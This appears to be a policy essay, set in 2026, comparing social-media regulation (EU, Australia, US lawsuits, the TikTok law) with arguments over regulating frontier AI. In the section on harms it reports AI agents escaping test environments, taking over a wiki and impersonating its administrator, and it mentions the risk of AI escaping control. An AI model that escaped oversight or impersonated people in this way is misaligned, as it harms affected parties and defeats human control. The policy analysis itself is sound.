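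Regulators succeeded most quickly against a product that was only weeks old. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission threatened to suspend the rewards, TikTok withdrew them within days, and that August it made a binding promise not to bring them back anywhere in the EU. Few people relied on the rewards yet, and TikTok's main app did not need them.

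Established features have been much harder to change. In May 2024 the Commission began investigating Meta's treatment of minors. In July 2026 it preliminarily found that Instagram and Facebook encouraged addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists the features at issue as infinite scrolling, autoplaying videos, notifications and personalized recommendations. Later that month the Commission also accused TikTok of failing to protect minors from risks such as cyberbullying and predatory behavior (MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026)).

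The risk assessments have sometimes been little more than paperwork. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes how the EU has begun to test them. On December 3, 2026, the Commission found, again provisionally, that Meta had not done enough about fraudulent advertisements, which had appeared billions of times in the EU. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports, according to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). An audit requirement for AI models could fail in the same way if regulators collected reports for years before checking whether anything had improved.

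The Commission imposed its first fine under the act in December 2025, ordering Elon Musk's platform X to pay €120 million. It found that the blue check marks X sold could mislead people about who had been verified, and that X gave researchers poor access to data and provided poor access to data about advertisements. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

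The American government treated the act as an attack on American companies. In August 2025, President Trump had threatened tariffs on countries with such rules. After the fine on X, his trade representative named European companies, including Spotify and SAP, that might face restrictions in the United States. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had promoted the act, and four campaigners from entering the country.

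It is hard to tell how much effect this pressure had. The Commission kept opening cases and publishing findings against American platforms, so it did not abandon the law. But a preliminary finding does a company little harm, and officials who feared tariffs could have delayed final decisions or chosen smaller fines without saying so. Companies' right to examine the evidence and reply could also explain the slow pace.

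### Australia's age limit

In December 2025 Australia became the first country to ban children under 16 from having social media accounts. The law punishes platforms that don't take reasonable steps to keep children out, but not children or their parents.

Meta alone removed 1,536,000 accounts from Facebook and Instagram in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). But a child can have several accounts and open another after losing one, so this figure does not show how many children stopped using the platforms.

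Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports the first results of a government study from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety.

| Australian under-16s | December 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% | Down 10.3 points |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% | Down 4.4 points |

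Account ownership fell by a fifth, but use fell by only a twentieth. If everyone with an account also used it, the share of children using social media without one rose from about 34% to 39%. Using it without an account is often legal, because the law covers accounts and anyone can watch many YouTube videos without logging in. Australian schools are on summer holiday for part of December and most of January, so some of the fall in use might have happened without the law.

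Most children who had accounts before the ban either kept them or made new ones. The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026) reports that the regulator blamed weak age checks. The decline was clearest on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). These results cover only three months, and Meta has since improved how it detects children and stops them from registering again.

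The penalties may be too small to make companies try harder. The maximum fine is A$49.5 million, or about US$35 million. Meta's revenue in 2025 was US$201 billion, so it took in the equivalent of the maximum fine roughly every hour and a half. In June 2026 the Australian government announced plans to double the maximum. By December the regulator was still investigating whether Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat were complying.

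Smalley (2026), in *Under pressure from Australia*, reports that dozens of countries and the EU have introduced age limits or are working on them, without waiting for the results of Australia's. Australia has far fewer people than the United States or the EU, and a company could have left without losing much revenue. The large platforms stayed, and other countries followed Australia instead of competing to attract the companies with looser rules. This is evidence against the claim that rivals always gain when one country acts first. But an age limit is easier to copy than a limit on AI development, because a country gains no military or industrial advantage by letting young teenagers use social media.

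### American juries and the states

The United States Congress did not pass a comparable law. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill that would have required platforms to protect minors from harmful design, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

Lawyers found another way by suing over the platforms' design instead of users' posts. If a girl sees a harmful video, Section 230 usually protects the company that hosted it. But the company itself decided to play the next video automatically and to send her a notification at midnight. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not automatically protect companies from such claims, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026).

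The first trials went badly for the companies. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026), and a higher court could still decide that Section 230 protects them. In November, Snap became the last defendant to settle a second Los Angeles case before trial (CBS News, *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*).

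Also in March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties. In August the judge added $567 million and required product changes, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18 and restrictions on AI chatbots, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

The largest case ended on August 26, when Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from American states and territories about a week after a trial began in Oakland. A federal judge approved the agreement with 29 of the states the same day (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main terms for users under 18:

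- a limit of two hours a day, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours
- no "like" counts and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed that is not personalized.

These terms change the product more than any fine has. Even the full $17.1 billion, spread over the ten years Meta has to pay, would average less than 1% of its 2025 revenue per year. Meta had calculated that the penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that extremely unlikely, but a company may want to avoid a jury even if it doesn't expect a penalty that large.

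The settlement leaves some of the most disputed features alone. It does not address infinite scrolling, as the Stanford researcher Jennifer King points out in a quote in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Teenagers have to opt in to the non-personalized feed, and most people keep the default setting. The states will probably have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so parents won't be able to judge the results for themselves. Most of the duties last ten years, but the time limit and night block initially last only five, according to CyberInsider.

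Meta also used the agreement against its competitors. It will pay about $5 billion of the total only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by similar rules. If they do, teenagers' daily limit on Meta's apps will fall to one hour. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers who face restrictions on one app move to another. That is probably true, and DuPont wanted international limits on CFCs for a similar reason. But Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying officials a bounty to impose rules on its rivals.

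TikTok made a similar bargain with Alabama a month later. It promised two-hour limits, overnight curfews and an end to the customized feed for the state's teenagers (Mallon, 2026, *Alabama teens getting their own version of TikTok under sweeping $100M deal*). Alabama receives $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Officials who stand to gain from further settlements have a reason to recommend them even if the terms are weak.

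One settlement may have made Google harder to replace in a Kentucky county's schools. More than 1,600 school districts filed complaints against social media companies in 2026. Breathitt County, whose case was due for an early trial, settled in May. Boninger (2026) argues in *Taken for a Googley Ride* that the county's agreement entrenches Google's products in the schools and releases the company from responsibility for future harm. Boninger thinks hundreds of other districts could receive the same offer.

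### The TikTok law

In April 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business by January 19, 2025. If it did not, American app stores and hosting companies would have to stop supporting TikTok. Legislators feared that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched. The law began as a national security measure, not mainly as a response to public backlash.

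In March 2024 TikTok urged its about 170 million American users to call Congress, and the calls overwhelmed some offices. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025, and TikTok shut itself down in the United States the following night.

TikTok was back within a day. Trump had tried to ban it in 2020 but now credited it with helping him win young voters, and he promised not to enforce the law. App stores faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million users, so Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until February, when the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be liable. The law allowed one 90-day extension, and only if a sale was already in progress, but Trump delayed enforcement for a year.

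Under the deal that closed in January 2026, ByteDance kept 19.9% of the new American company, just below the law's 20% limit. The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each took 15%. The new company licenses ByteDance's recommendation algorithm and retrains it on American data. Critics doubt this is legal, because the law also bans cooperation with ByteDance on running the algorithm.

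Congress and the courts could thus force a change of ownership on an app that half the country used, but they could not make a president enforce the law on time. Voters' habits protected TikTok far more than investment did. Support for a ban had fallen from 50% of Americans in March 2023 to about a third by early 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. As with the seat-belt interlock, officials retreated from a rule that people would have noticed every day.

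### Was waiting fatal?

Late rules are possible, even for Meta, one of the world's most valuable companies. American states have made it agree to limit how long teenagers can use its main products. An entire country has removed children's accounts, although many have come back. Blumenthal's warning is therefore wrong if it means that late rules are impossible, but it could also mean that they require too great a sacrifice.

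The second claim depends on how much harm the platforms did in the meantime, which researchers still dispute. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, and *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived, compared with students at colleges that did not have it yet. This is better evidence than the rise in depression as smartphones spread, but the Facebook of 2004 had no algorithmic feed and its users were young adults. If the harm to children is as serious as the states alleged, the delay did great damage, because someone who joined Instagram at 13 when it opened in 2010 was 29 when Meta settled.

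It is also too early to say whether the late rules are making children healthier or safer. The Massachusetts attorney general gave Meta four to six months to introduce most of the protections for teenagers, so many of them had not taken effect by early December 2026. Australia has published results for only three months of its ban. Both the protections and the ban depend on age checks, which a determined teenager may be able to get around.

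Most of the rules that changed social media products apply to minors, and companies can accept them because adults provide most of their revenue. With the GDPR, the EU tried to change the advertising business, and the largest platforms resisted for years. Regulators may have similar trouble with AI. A company might readily limit how long children can talk to a chatbot but fight a rule that would slow the development of its most capable models.

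Section 230 was itself an early intervention, and it became as hard to change as the platforms. Lawyers needed almost thirty years to find an argument around it that persuaded juries, and appeals courts may still reject that argument. Waiting to regulate AI would leave legislators free to act later, but a law passed now to protect AI companies from lawsuits or from the states could bind them for decades.

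## Arguments for and against regulating AI at this stage

Even if a government can regulate AI, doing so may be unwise. Opponents fear losing ground to China, delaying medical advances and writing rules that soon become outdated. Supporters think the dangers are now clear enough to act on and that some could become irreversible. Most of these arguments apply much better to some rules than to others.

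### Would foreign rivals gain?

One argument against regulating AI now is that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will overtake them. According to the technology newsletter Gradient Flow, many AI executives want slower progress but won't slow down alone, because they expect their competitors or China to carry on. This fear is most reasonable if AI systems can soon improve themselves, since even a short lead could then grow. But according to Gradient Flow, there is no clear evidence yet that any company has such an advantage, and people don't agree on what winning the race would mean.

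A rule that delays releases helps rivals less than a rule that slows research. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones. If every new model has to wait a month for an audit, the lead in released models falls to five months and stays there, because research can continue during the audit. If a rule instead slows American progress by a quarter, the lead shrinks by three months a year and disappears after two years, unless China slows down too.

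Rules on selling AI can also bind foreign companies, as the American exhaust rules did. China has its own AI rules, which Gradient Flow says include restrictions on some companion chatbots, mandatory labels for AI-generated content and legal limits on dismissing workers just because AI can do their jobs. These rules haven't stopped Chinese developers from competing, but none of them limits how capable a model may become.

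Attempts to hold China back may have the opposite effect in the long run. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American controls would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. The commentators have an interest in discouraging controls, but a company that can't buy American chips has a strong reason to develop Chinese ones.

### The American talks with China

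President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026. Their May talks in Beijing produced no signed agreement on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). They met again in Washington in late September. Xi publicly called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump said of AI regulation that he intended to "leave it exactly where it is", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026).

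The September summit did produce a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also promised that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could help in a narrow set of cases. For example, if an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and attacked a Chinese hospital, American officials could use the channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack.

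On November 19 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

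None of these outcomes limits what companies may build or lets either country check what the other is doing. So opponents of a unilateral speed limit are right that China has not agreed to slow down. The talks are weaker evidence that it never would, since Xi spoke in favor of safeguards while Trump resisted them. Xi risked little by saying so, and the only way to test whether he meant it is to propose a limit that inspectors could verify.

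### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain will lead the G20, which includes both the United States and China, in 2027. On November 30, 2026, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
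- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third aims could become rules fairly easily, because some American and European laws already require similar things. The first is harder, because governments can't verify a promise to control AI if nobody knows how to keep it. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a November 29 letter to Burnham from the AI Security Institute (2026), the British government body that tests frontier models. In it, the institute said researchers had found no reliable way to make a model do what its developers want every time.

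Britain has little power to make others agree. Companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and Britain has no law on frontier AI, as MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Burnham is therefore asking other governments to accept principles that Britain has not yet made binding at home.

The Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason to join, because those that stayed out stood to lose trade. Burnham's proposal has no comparable penalty so far. Britain can instead offer the institute's expertise, which Burnham has invited other countries to use. The institute also plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. A common way to test models would be useful even without a treaty, because governments could write it into their own laws.

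The other difficulty is that the G20 summit Burnham will host in Manchester isn't until November 2027, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). If AI is as close to a dangerous "tipping point" as Burnham thinks, a year is a long time to wait for principles that each country would then have to put into law.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the model and modify it, and its safeguards are often easy to remove. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). An American safety law may therefore do little to stop an American criminal from using a dangerous model.

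These open-weight models generally trail the best American closed models, whose weights stay private, but Hedlin reports that the gap is narrowing. In July the AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind in hacking ability.

Delaying public access to a model by even a few months can be valuable. If a new model can find security holes in widely used software, a rule that limits it to trusted users at first gives software companies time to fix those holes before a downloadable model can find them too. Such a delay is less useful against biological weapons, because a few months is too short to make people resistant to them.

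Governments also keep some control over who can run the largest models, since these need specialized hardware. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious chokepoint. But smaller models can run on a personal device, where no government could realistically watch every user.

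A ban on downloadable models would also have drawbacks. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia organized an open letter against limits on these models, which the Trump administration had considered. Most of the industry supported the letter, and OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not initially sign, according to *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). Both sides had commercial interests, because Nvidia sells chips to people who run these models and Anthropic competes with the models.

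The existence of downloadable models is a strong argument against any rule that depends on keeping an ability secret forever, but a weak one against rules on how hospitals use AI, who pays for a data center's power or whether a company must report an accident.

### Laws that go out of date

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the leading developers' software. A legislature might spend two years on one bill. California's SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and the law's reporting rule did not cover that kind of attack.

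Legislators can partly avoid this problem by setting a goal and letting an agency update the details, much as the members of the Montreal Protocol tighten its limits without negotiating a new treaty. The British committee recommends a general legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower rules for known risks. A general duty can cover an accident that nobody foresaw, but companies can't be sure in advance what it requires of them.

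This solution needs a capable agency. The American government's unit for testing new AI models has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Britain's institute has the experts, but it is not a regulator and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation.

### Do rules protect the largest companies?

Compliance costs burden small companies most. A $20 million annual audit program would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that takes in $20 billion a year and 20% at one that takes in $100 million. Legislators can exempt small companies, as California and New York mostly did, but a small company could still build a dangerous model.

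Large companies may also gain influence over the rules. In 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture in AI, according to SCL, a British technology law society. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs another parliamentary committee, objected that the head of a public research funding agency had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while keeping his post. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" in her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026).

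But the AI industry was already concentrated before most of these rules existed. Five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, which she gave as a British minister. A startup needs billions of dollars for chips to train a frontier model, so an audit would add relatively little to its expenses. The objection is more serious for startups that build products with other companies' models, but legislators could spare them by placing most duties on the company that trained the model.

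### What delay would cost

If AI does as much good as its developers hope, every delay will harm people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

The economic benefits are easier to estimate. The British committee cites estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could raise labor productivity growth in Britain by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year. At the upper end, yearly output would rise by about an extra £38 billion each year, so delaying the whole process by a year would leave the economy about £38 billion smaller in every year of the following decade. At the lower end, the loss would be about £12 billion a year. By the same simple calculation, a month's delay would cost between £1 billion and £3 billion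 a year.

These figures overstate what most rules would cost. Businesses have not yet made full use of existing models, and an audit of the next model would not stop them from doing so. The committee also argues that people will adopt AI more slowly if they do not trust it, so a rule that prevents accidents could speed up adoption. That is plausible, though companies and governments often make the same claim about rules they favor for other reasons.

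The argument is strongest against limits on the most capable models, because medical researchers may need those models. Amodei nevertheless wants AI models to improve more slowly. He expects progress to "still seem fast", so he must think the added safety is worth a short delay to some cures.

### Is the anger aimed at the right target?

Gradient Flow argues that data centers have become a proxy for AI in general. One complex in Port Washington, Wisconsin, is about two miles long. Residents can see and hear it, but nobody can watch a company train a model that might help someone build a weapon. Voters who block a data center may not make any model safer.

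They may also overestimate how much water a data center uses. Many newer data centers recycle their cooling water, and some use less water than nearby golf courses. Electricity use is a more substantial concern. A local ban can also reduce future tax revenue. Microsoft was due to pay about $19.6 million in property taxes in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in 2026, or roughly $700 per resident. A company that builds elsewhere may also choose a place with weaker environmental rules or less public oversight.

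A shortage of computing power could also leave the best models to banks, governments and large companies, which can outbid everyone else. People who opposed data centers because they distrust the powerful would then have given the powerful a greater advantage. Similarly, Germans who opposed nuclear power because they feared for their health got more coal smoke when the reactors closed.

Others think the two worries are connected. IHRB's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), an essay from a human rights group, attributes both the opposition to data centers and the unease about frontier models to the same failure, which is that people affected by AI have no real say over either. Gradient Flow finds that environmentalists, labor activists, social conservatives and AI safety advocates increasingly want similar policies for different reasons. Politicians who need these groups' votes have a reason to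 regulate models as well as data centers.

That would require someone to turn the anger into a workable law. The essay *Artificial Debates* predicts that an opportunistic politician will campaign to ban AI because "ban it" is a simpler message than careful regulation. It compares this with Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol for thirteen years despite its popularity. The repeal suggests that a ban on something people use every day may not last. But a failed ban could use up the public attention that a better law would have needed.

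### Harms that are no longer hypothetical

The main argument against regulating a technology early is that nobody yet knows what harm it will do. This half of the Collingridge dilemma is now weaker for AI because some of the harms have already happened. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) counts three major incidents by early September 2026 in which AI agents got out of closed test environments and took unauthorized actions online. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. They also imitated the administrator's username by replacing a letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months without disclosing it.

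Governments have been attacked too. Burnham said the speed and nature of a recent attack on Britain's welfare department suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation was not finished.

Legislators can have evidence of harm without knowing which rule would prevent it. In the same letter, the AI Security Institute told Burnham there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques can keep more capable systems safe. This makes the danger more serious, but it also means an auditor can't certify that such a system is safe. The case for reporting incidents and keeping test systems off the internet is much stronger, because the accidents showed what had gone wrong.

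### Company leaders' own warnings

Heads of AI companies have begun asking for restraint. Amodei wrote in September that he had become convinced over the previous few months that companies must slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. Amodei also wants a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

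Executives know more than outsiders about their unreleased models, so their warnings deserve some weight. But they also profit from making AI seem powerful, and a slowdown could protect a leading company from its competitors. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while describing a market worth $30 trillion.

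Karpf's suspicion is a good reason not to let Amodei write the rules, but it is a poor argument against having any. Even sincere executives may be unable to stop, because a company that slows down alone can lose its customers and investors. A law that applies to every company would solve that problem within one country. Legislators can also test whether executives are sincere by proposing a law that would cost their companies money.

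### Does the public have a right to decide?

Some people think the public should have a say in AI even if it chooses unwisely. Gradient Flow describes three reasons AI developers give for their work: someone will build the technology anyway, the benefits could outweigh even severe risks, and the technical problem is fascinating. None of these involves asking the public for permission. Founders can choose to risk their own careers or companies, but an AI disaster would also harm people who never agreed to the risk.

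Some evidence suggests that the public wants more control over AI. *Artificial Debates* cites a survey of nearly 3,000 British adults in which 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, while only 10% had confidence in voluntary industry guidelines.

The right to decide includes the right to leave AI alone, so this argument supports public control but not any particular rule. It also leaves open which public should decide. A town can reasonably refuse a noisy building, but its residents have no special claim to decide how fast the whole world gets new medicines. National elections are a better way to decide that, although voters in other countries would still bear some of the risk.

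### Visible chips and buildings

Regulators can monitor frontier AI more easily than most software because training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips, a large building and a great deal of power. Five companies control most of the computing power, so a government could learn a lot about frontier AI by requiring reports from a handful of firms.

A large data center is easy to find, but an inspector can't tell from outside whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Companies would have to keep records of large training runs and let inspectors check them. Training may also become harder to detect as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. If, for example, the computing power needed to reach a certain ability halved every year, a developer would need only an eighth of the original amount after three years, and a fixed legal threshold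 would miss a growing number of dangerous models. This is a reason to regulate while training still requires large data centers.

### Acting early or waiting: an illustrative example

Some damage from AI can't be undone, which is a reason to regulate early. A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and nobody knows whether humans could regain control of an AI system that had escaped. But rules can also be hard to undo, as the long history of American railway rate control shows, so waiting sometimes makes sense.

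Suppose AI might cause harm worth 100. A rule made now costs 10 and prevents all of it. If the government waits, it will learn whether the harm is real, but by then harm worth 20 will have happened and the rule will cost 25.

Acting early always means a loss of 10. Waiting means no loss if the danger turns out to be imaginary, and a loss of 20 + 25 = 45 if it is real. If the chance that it is real is *p*, the average loss from waiting is 45*p*, so acting early is better when *p* is above 10/45, or about 22%. The average loss from waiting is 4.5 if *p* is 10% and 22.5 if *p* is 50%.

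Now suppose the government waited and the harm proved real. The first 20 is already lost, but a rule that costs 25 and prevents the remaining 80 still leaves people better off by 55. Regulating late is therefore still worthwhile, although acting earlier would have been better.

Different assumptions can reverse both results.

| Change to the example | Act early if the chance of harm exceeds | Is a late rule still worth having? |
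|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | Yes, by 55 |
| 60 of the harm happens before anyone confirms it | 12% | Yes, by 15 |
| 80 of the harm happens before anyone confirms it | 10% | No, it costs 5 more than it saves |
| The late rule costs 90 | 10% | No, it costs 10 more than it saves |
| The early rule costs 50 | Never | Yes, by 55 |
| The early rule prevents only 80 of the harm | 40% | Yes, by 55 |
| Foreign or downloadable models cause three-quarters of the harm under any rule | 40% | No, it costs 5 more than it saves |

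Waiting makes the most sense if an early rule would delay large benefits or would probably miss its target. The case for acting early is strongest if most of the harm would come at once, because a sudden catastrophe may leave no chance to make a late rule. A 10% risk would then be enough to justify an early one. The example also assumes that waiting produces a clear answer. If researchers still can't tell how dangerous AI is after several more years, the government will have accepted the risks of delay and learned little.

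The case for regulating now has to be judged separately for each danger AI poses, although people often argue about AI as if it were a single danger. AI agents have already broken into other people's computers, so a rule against that would come late. A rule to keep people from losing control of an AI system that builds its own successors would still be early, because that hasn't happened yet. If the danger turned out to be imaginary, an early rule would do less harm if it expired automatically.

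### What each kind of rule could change

Legislators can choose from several kinds of rules, and each suits a different problem.

| Instrument | What it could change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | How much care developers take | A company can't pay for a catastrophe |
| Audits before release | Which models reach the public, and with what safeguards | They miss models used only inside a company |
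| Licensing | Whether a company may train or sell a model at all | It can be slow and protect existing companies |
| Limits on computing power | How quickly the largest models improve | They do little about small models or foreign ones |
| Taxes | The cost of building, and who shares the gains | They treat safe and dangerous models alike |
| Public stakes | Who receives the profits, and perhaps who votes on decisions | They give the government a reason to protect profits |

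Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause without requiring officials to predict which models are dangerous. But it works badly for the largest risks, because a company can lose only what it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is $10 billion. It would have no financial reason to buy a $30 billion safeguard, even though the safeguard would be worth the price to everyone else. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers could pay such a claim.

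Audits can catch a problem before it harms anyone, but only if they happen early enough. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models. OpenAI was still testing its models privately when they attacked Hugging Face, so an audit shortly before release would have come too late. Evaluators who work inside a company could see more. Amodei compares METR, a group that independently monitors Anthropic, to bank regulators. Karpf objects in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that bank regulators are effective only because the government can punish banks that ignore them.

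A license would give the government the power to restrict or halt a model, since it could refuse or withdraw permission. The British committee lists the lack of such a power among ten gaps in the country's rules. Licensing suits a few frontier developers much better than thousands of small companies. It also gives officials wide discretion, which they could use to punish a company for its opinions, as a California court found the federal government had done to Anthropic.

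Of these instruments, only limits on computing power directly slow the development of the largest models. They could therefore allow more time for safety research, but they would also delay AI's benefits and shrink any lead over China. A government could reduce these drawbacks by setting a high limit, or by preparing a limit in advance and applying it only if other countries applied one too.

Taxes and public stakes in AI companies address fairness more than safety. A $50 million tax on a $1 billion training run would raise its cost by 5%, whether the model was dangerous or harmless, and few companies would cancel a project over that. The revenue could compensate people who lose their jobs or live near a data center. A public stake could also fund this compensation, but only a large one would give the government much say over a company's decisions.

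The choice also depends on what a government would have to undo if it were wrong. It could repeal a reporting duty or an audit requirement with little harm, but a long halt to training might leave the country's developers behind for years. Incident reports can also help legislators decide whether they need a stricter rule, provided the law requires companies to report accidents during private tests.
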